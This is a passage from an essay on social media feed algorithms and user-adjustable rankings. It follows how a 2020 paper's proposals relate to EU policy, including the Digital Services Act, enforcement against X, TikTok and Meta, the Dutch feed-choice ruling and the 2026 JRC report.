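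The general picture is consistent with an earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which compared Twitter's ranking with a purely chronological feed. The audit found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

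Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the ranking also changes what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement, moved their opinions in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on the views or follows of people who had been using it. Similar experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election changed what people saw without measurably changing several political attitudes over three months.

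The asymmetry on X is a problem for self-nudging. One likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they followed under the old ranking, so those accounts still fill the chronological feed. A user who changes her settings after years on the default may therefore also have to review whom she follows.

### Tests of feeds that users rank themselves

The closest test of the 2020 paper's adjustable feed is in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). The system uses the same arithmetic as the mock-up, with values in place of references and likes. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, one point of tradition counts as much as four points of security.

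In the main experiment, 250 people used such sliders to re-rank posts from their own X feeds. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order bore almost no relation to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06). Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds, one with their ranking and one with X's, and tried to pick out their own. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one succeeded 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 2020 mock-up includes a button for adding more criteria, and the lower success rate with several sliders is a reason to use it sparingly.

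Users also reordered only the posts that X's engagement-based ranking had already selected for them. The experiment did not measure whether the new feeds were more accurate. A feed that matches someone's values could be more pleasant to read and still mislead them, and Epstein acknowledges in the Stanford article that re-ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

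Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a tool for the social network Bluesky that lets users write their own feeds and inspect the ranking. Ten people compared three versions. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work, and it mattered more whether people could see what a setting had done and correct it. This supports the 2020 paper's pairing of visible scores with adjustable weights, although ten people is a very small sample. No one seems to have tested a feed that users rank by references or other signs of epistemic quality.

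### Whether people use the controls

In all these experiments, the researchers recruited people to try the controls. The paper assumes that ordinary users would bother to use them, but the figures from live platforms are discouraging. In 2016, a few months after introducing its algorithmic timeline, Twitter reported that 2% of users had turned it off (Statt, *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline*). Bluesky offers thousands of feeds made by its users, but *Bluesky* (2024) found that only about 139,000 of 5 million users, or 2.8%, had ever liked one. More may have used them, but the record of which feeds people pin to their home screens is private.

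The largest platforms have had to offer users in the European Union a feed not based on profiling since 2023. Adoption has been modest, according to The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, and the industry takes this as proof that people do not want such a feed.

That conclusion doesn't follow while the design works against the choice. Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen the feed without profiling back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app, as Fabbri (2026) describes in *Ineffective by design*. A Dutch court ordered Meta to make the choice persist, and Meta did so in the Netherlands in January 2026. Comparing Dutch users' choices with those of users elsewhere in the EU, where the reset remained, would show how much of the low uptake comes from the design, but no such figures seem to be public. Fabbri welcomes the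 ruling but leaves open whether people will use the controls even when they work. Statt raises a more basic doubt about the 2% at Twitter, questioning how many users knew the timeline was algorithmic at all.

Newer controls are easier to use. By January 2026, according to The National's *How to train your algorithm* (2026), Threads and YouTube were testing ways to request content in plain language, and X had announced that users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok. Typing "fewer health scares" is much easier than setting 19 sliders, but the user cannot see how the feed weighs that request against everything else. EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* similarly notes that, even with Instagram's tool, the company's ranking systems might still make most of the decisions. Such tools allow some self-nudging,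 but without the visible criteria that were supposed to support it.

### What ranking does to the people who post

Even a user with full control of her feed can only choose among the posts that exist. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and this gradually changes the supply for everyone. The change could do harm even if no single feed changed anyone's opinion within a few weeks, so experiments that find no effect on attitudes cannot rule out such harm. The article is a commentary, and the size of the effect is not yet known.

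The 2020 paper predicts that a critical mass of careful users will improve the supply of content. Suppose, as an invented example, that adding good sources to an article doubles its reach among people who rank by references, but makes it duller, so that it loses a tenth of its reach among everyone else. If 3% of users rank by references, the article's total reach falls by about 7% (0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.93). The publisher breaks even only if about 9% of users rank by references, roughly three times the share of Bluesky users who had liked a custom feed.

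The paper's comparison with Wikipedia is also weaker here than it looks, because a few Wikipedia contributors can improve an article for every reader, while a few people who adjust their feeds improve only their own unless publishers respond. Changing the default ranking would affect every user, but the platform company controls the default. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that engagement falls by half without the algorithm, which gives the company a strong reason to keep it.

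## From the paper to European digital policy

Much of what the 2020 paper proposes would need a law, because companies profit from their current rankings. Within months, all of its authors except Sunstein had presented their ideas to European policymakers.

### A citation trail that stops short of the law

Lewandowsky, Hertwig and Lorenz-Spreen wrote the report *Technology and Democracy* with nine co-authors. They finished the manuscript in August, two months after the paper came out, and the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2020), published it in October. JRC reports do not commit the Commission to any policy. The preface expresses the hope that the report will help with two then forthcoming initiatives, the European Democracy Action Plan and the Digital Services Act (DSA).

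The JRC report describes four "pressure points" where platforms affect political behaviour without much public oversight. They are the attention economy (the sale of users' attention to advertisers), choice architecture, algorithmic content curation, and misinformation and disinformation. On choice architecture, Knowledge4Policy's *Technology and Democracy* (2025), the Commission's online summary, notes that leaving a platform is much more complicated than joining one.

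The chapter on policy cites the 2020 paper and adopts much of it, including the distinction between endogenous and exogenous cues, the display of sharing cascades, and counting people who merely scroll past a post. It goes further by turning the paper's mock-up of a transparent feed into an option for legislators, who could require feeds to include indicators of epistemic quality and companies to disclose the variables behind a ranking and their weights. The authors say this would not be censorship because it would not mandate content. That is true in that nobody would have to delete anything, but a rule that gave weight to references would still favour some lawful posts over others.

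The European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan*, published on 3 December 2020, cites the JRC report in a footnote to a sentence about online campaigns that combine personal data and artificial intelligence with psychological profiling and micro-targeting. The footnote supports the description of a problem, not one of the paper's remedies. The plan also promised a law on political advertising, which the EU adopted in 2024, so the citation is more closely related to that law than to any rule about feeds.

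Other passages in the plan look more like the paper. The European Commission wanted platforms to give users "access to indicators of the trustworthiness of sources", and citizens to learn to check who is behind a piece of information before sharing it. But platforms had already promised to support such indicators in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, two years before the paper.

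The DSA raises the same difficulty. It requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, which resembles the paper's call to disclose sorting criteria, but a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat business customers had already used that phrase for the ranking of sellers. No published document appears to show that the paper shaped any provision of the DSA. However, three of its authors were advising the Commission while it prepared the law, and the Commission cited their advice on a related subject.

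### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the EU adopted it in 2022. Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms in general, except those run by the smallest companies. The other articles in the table apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

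| Article | Main duty | Closest idea in the 2020 paper | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Do not deceive or manipulate users through the design of the interface | Companies can defeat a rule through design, as with pre-ticked consent boxes | Practices that EU data protection or consumer law already covers |
| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria in the terms and conditions, and make any choice of ranking easy to reach | A feed that shows its sorting criteria and lets users change them | Scores beside posts, adjustable weights, and any duty to offer a choice |
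| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and other public interests | Private design decisions have public consequences | Any specific duty to show references, readership or sharing histories |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | Users should be able to escape opaque personalisation | Ranking by epistemic quality |
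| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying those risks | Research on platforms should be independent of the industry | A right to run experiments on the platform |

The exclusion in Article 25 leaves the consent box, the paper's own example of manipulative design, to data protection law. Article 27 guarantees only nominal transparency, because a company can comply by describing its criteria in its terms and conditions, which few people read. The paper instead proposed showing the criteria beside each post. Article 38 comes closer to giving users control, but a company can satisfy it with a purely chronological feed, which may be full of rumours.

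Article 35 leaves the most room for the paper's proposals. Its list of possible safeguards includes changing the interface to give users more information, so a platform could respond to a public health risk by showing sources and sharing histories, or it could choose another safeguard from the list.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The enforcement case closest to the paper's concerns is the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025, imposed in part because X sold "verified" status, shown by a blue tick, without meaningfully checking who was behind an account. The tick is an exogenous cue, and it stopped being hard to game once anyone could buy it. The fine also covered X's obstruction of researchers' access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that manipulative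 designs remain widespread and hard to detect, and one fine does not show that companies generally obey Article 25.

The Commission has used the articles on systemic risk mainly against designs it considers addictive. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok, arguing that infinite scrolling can put users into "autopilot mode". A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook followed in July, with a possible fine in the billions of euros (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). In November the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because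 of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

These cases could force larger changes to feeds than anything in the 2020 paper, but they concern compulsive use and its effects on health. Making a feed less compulsive would not necessarily make its content more accurate. Scharfbillig and colleagues see another gap in the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate risks but does not make them liable for the resulting harm to society, even if someone could prove that they caused it.

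### The Dutch ruling on feed choice

Before the Commission acted on users' choice of feed, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom brought the case that made Meta stop resetting that choice in the Netherlands. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. As Fabbri explains, the court reasoned that moving from one part of an app to another is not a deliberate change of mind, and that making users choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court also considered the resets contrary to Article 25.

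Meta asked for the order to lapse after the Dutch elections at the end of October, and said the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that on those terms Meta would never have complied. When Meta made the changes, about 4% of users did not get them at first.

In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days, which the judges thought too weak an incentive for a company of its size. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

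The judges rejected the group's complaint that Instagram hides the alternative feed behind a small downward arrow. They found it "sufficiently plausible" that users recognise the arrow as a menu. A simple usability test could have shown whether users do, but the judgment mentions no such test. The 2020 paper proposed using this kind of evidence to inform regulation.

The legal position is not final. Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach for the purposes of the appeal, but told the court it would contest the finding in full proceedings. In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. By July the Commission had issued no guidance on what Article 27 requires of such controls. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often people use them.

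### Changing the business model

In April 2026, the JRC published *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig et al.), in which the same three authors and nine others asked for much more than better controls. The JRC says the report informs the Commission's work on protecting democracy, including the European Democracy Shield, its current programme against disinformation and foreign interference.

Scharfbillig and colleagues keep accuracy prompts, lateral reading and self-nudging in their report, and suggest that the EU could oblige platforms to offer free self-management tools. But they judge that such measures are "likely dwarfed" by the engagement-based business model. They say the same of fact-checking, content moderation and better spaces for public debate, so they are not simply ranking regulation above individual skills. They offer no common measure for the comparison, and concede that evidence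 on system-level measures is limited because platforms restrict access to data.

One of their arguments explains why individual skill may not be enough. In the studies they cite, people wanted payment to give up social media on their own but were willing to pay for everyone, including their friends, to give it up together. If many users stay only because everyone else does, teaching each of them to manage a feed will not help them leave.

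Interoperability would weaken that hold by letting separate services exchange data, as telephone networks and email providers do. A user could move to a rival network and still see her friends' posts, or an outside company could curate what she sees on the old one. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, has interoperability rules for messaging services, and the Commission must evaluate whether to extend them to social networks.

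The authors would add an "in situ data right", which would let users bring their own algorithms. If a user trusted a public library to rank health news, for example, Facebook would have to let the library's algorithm run inside Facebook, where her data already are. Under interoperability alone, companies negotiate with each other, but this right would require every company that wants to curate her feed, including Facebook, to get her permission.

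Such a right might overcome a limitation of the experiments with adjustable feeds on X, which could only reorder posts that X had already selected. If the right extended far enough, the library's algorithm could choose from everything available to her. But her feed also contains information about her friends, who have not agreed to let the library process it. Someone would also have to pay for the algorithm, and few people may look for a new control, since few have used the simpler ones that already exist.

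A tax on digital advertising would not require users to do anything. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million. A company with $600 million in such revenue would pay $50 million, or about 8%, and one with $10 billion would pay $4.75 billion, or 47.5%. Companies above the threshold would keep only half of each additional advertising dollar, so subscriptions would become more attractive. Scharfbillig and colleagues also like the tax because it does not depend on what anyone posts.

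The tax might not change feeds as much as the authors hope. A company that still relied on advertising would earn more by holding people's attention for longer, even if it kept only half the gain. The tax improves the feed only if the company moves to subscriptions, and subscription services also want customers to keep coming back. The authors acknowledge that some people could not afford to pay for every app.

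They also suggest raising the tax according to how much harmful content auditors find in a sample of posts, as a government might tax a factory for the toxicity of its waste. They believe this can avoid regulating speech, but that seems doubtful, since an official would have to define "harmful" and the tax would lose the neutrality that made it attractive.

A more experimental idea is to let people stake money on the accuracy of what they post, and lose it if a panel of ordinary citizens finds the claim false. In one experiment, participants who earned money for sharing interesting headlines shared more false ones than true ones. When they could choose to stake money on a headline's accuracy, they shared considerably more true ones. A stake is in effect a new exogenous cue, and it is harder to game than a reference list because lying costs money. The researchers recognise that rich propagandists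 could still afford to lie.

### Do behavioural remedies get in the way?

The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein made the general case for systemic reform in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). "I-frame" policies try to change individual behaviour within existing rules, while "s-frame" policies change the rules. Both men had worked on i-frame policies and came to regret their dominance. They argue that these policies have had disappointingly small effects, and that companies promote them because they make a systemic problem look like a personal failing. Their best-known example is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. The online equivalent would be a platform that sponsors media literacy lessons while opposing any limit on how it ranks posts.

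The more serious part of the objection is that small measures displace large ones. Small effects alone are less damaging, because a cheap measure with a small effect can still be worth having. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. Support no longer fell when people learned how little the nudge would achieve and the tax seemed less costly. This suggests that researchers can reduce the risk of displacement by being frank about small effects, though nobody seems to have run the same test with online misinformation and platform regulation.

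Sunstein has never held that nudges are enough. In *Nudge*, he and Thaler call for putting a price on pollution as well as informing consumers. Hertwig and Herzog answer that people need some protection while slower reforms proceed. Hertwig and his co-authors had also anticipated the charge about companies. In the Joint Research Centre's 2020 report, they warned that platforms could use any behavioural intervention to shift responsibility onto users, and said that such interventions must complement "robust regulations", not replace them.

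These replies answer the claim that the two approaches are incompatible, but they do not settle how to divide limited money and political attention between them. On that question, Scharfbillig and colleagues largely agree with Chater and Loewenstein in the 2026 report. They write that it is misleading to blame individuals for being misinformed, and they place responsibility on platform companies and the laws that permit their designs.

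The call for regulation is consistent with the 2020 paper, which already described platforms as private regulators and offered its findings to public ones. At that time the authors mostly wanted to regulate what platforms show, and hoped that better-informed users would reward better content. By 2026 they no longer expected good content to succeed under the existing incentives, so they wanted to regulate how platforms make money instead.

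They have also become more willing to judge content, which the paper tried to avoid. The 2026 report recommends more fact-checking, cutting off advertising income to people who spread clearly identified misinformation, and credibility ratings for websites under democratic oversight, perhaps by citizens' assemblies. In a ten-country experiment they cite, ranking low-credibility websites lower in search results reduced engagement with misinformation by more than half. That is far more than accuracy prompts have achieved on live platforms, but it requires someone to decide which websites have low credibility.

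Some of the shift may come from the new co-authors. One of them, the economist Marshall Van Alstyne, had already argued for in situ data rights and for markets in which speakers vouch for their claims. The Max Planck Institute credits Hertwig, Lorenz-Spreen and Kozyreva with a substantial contribution to the report by Scharfbillig and colleagues, but does not say which parts they wrote.
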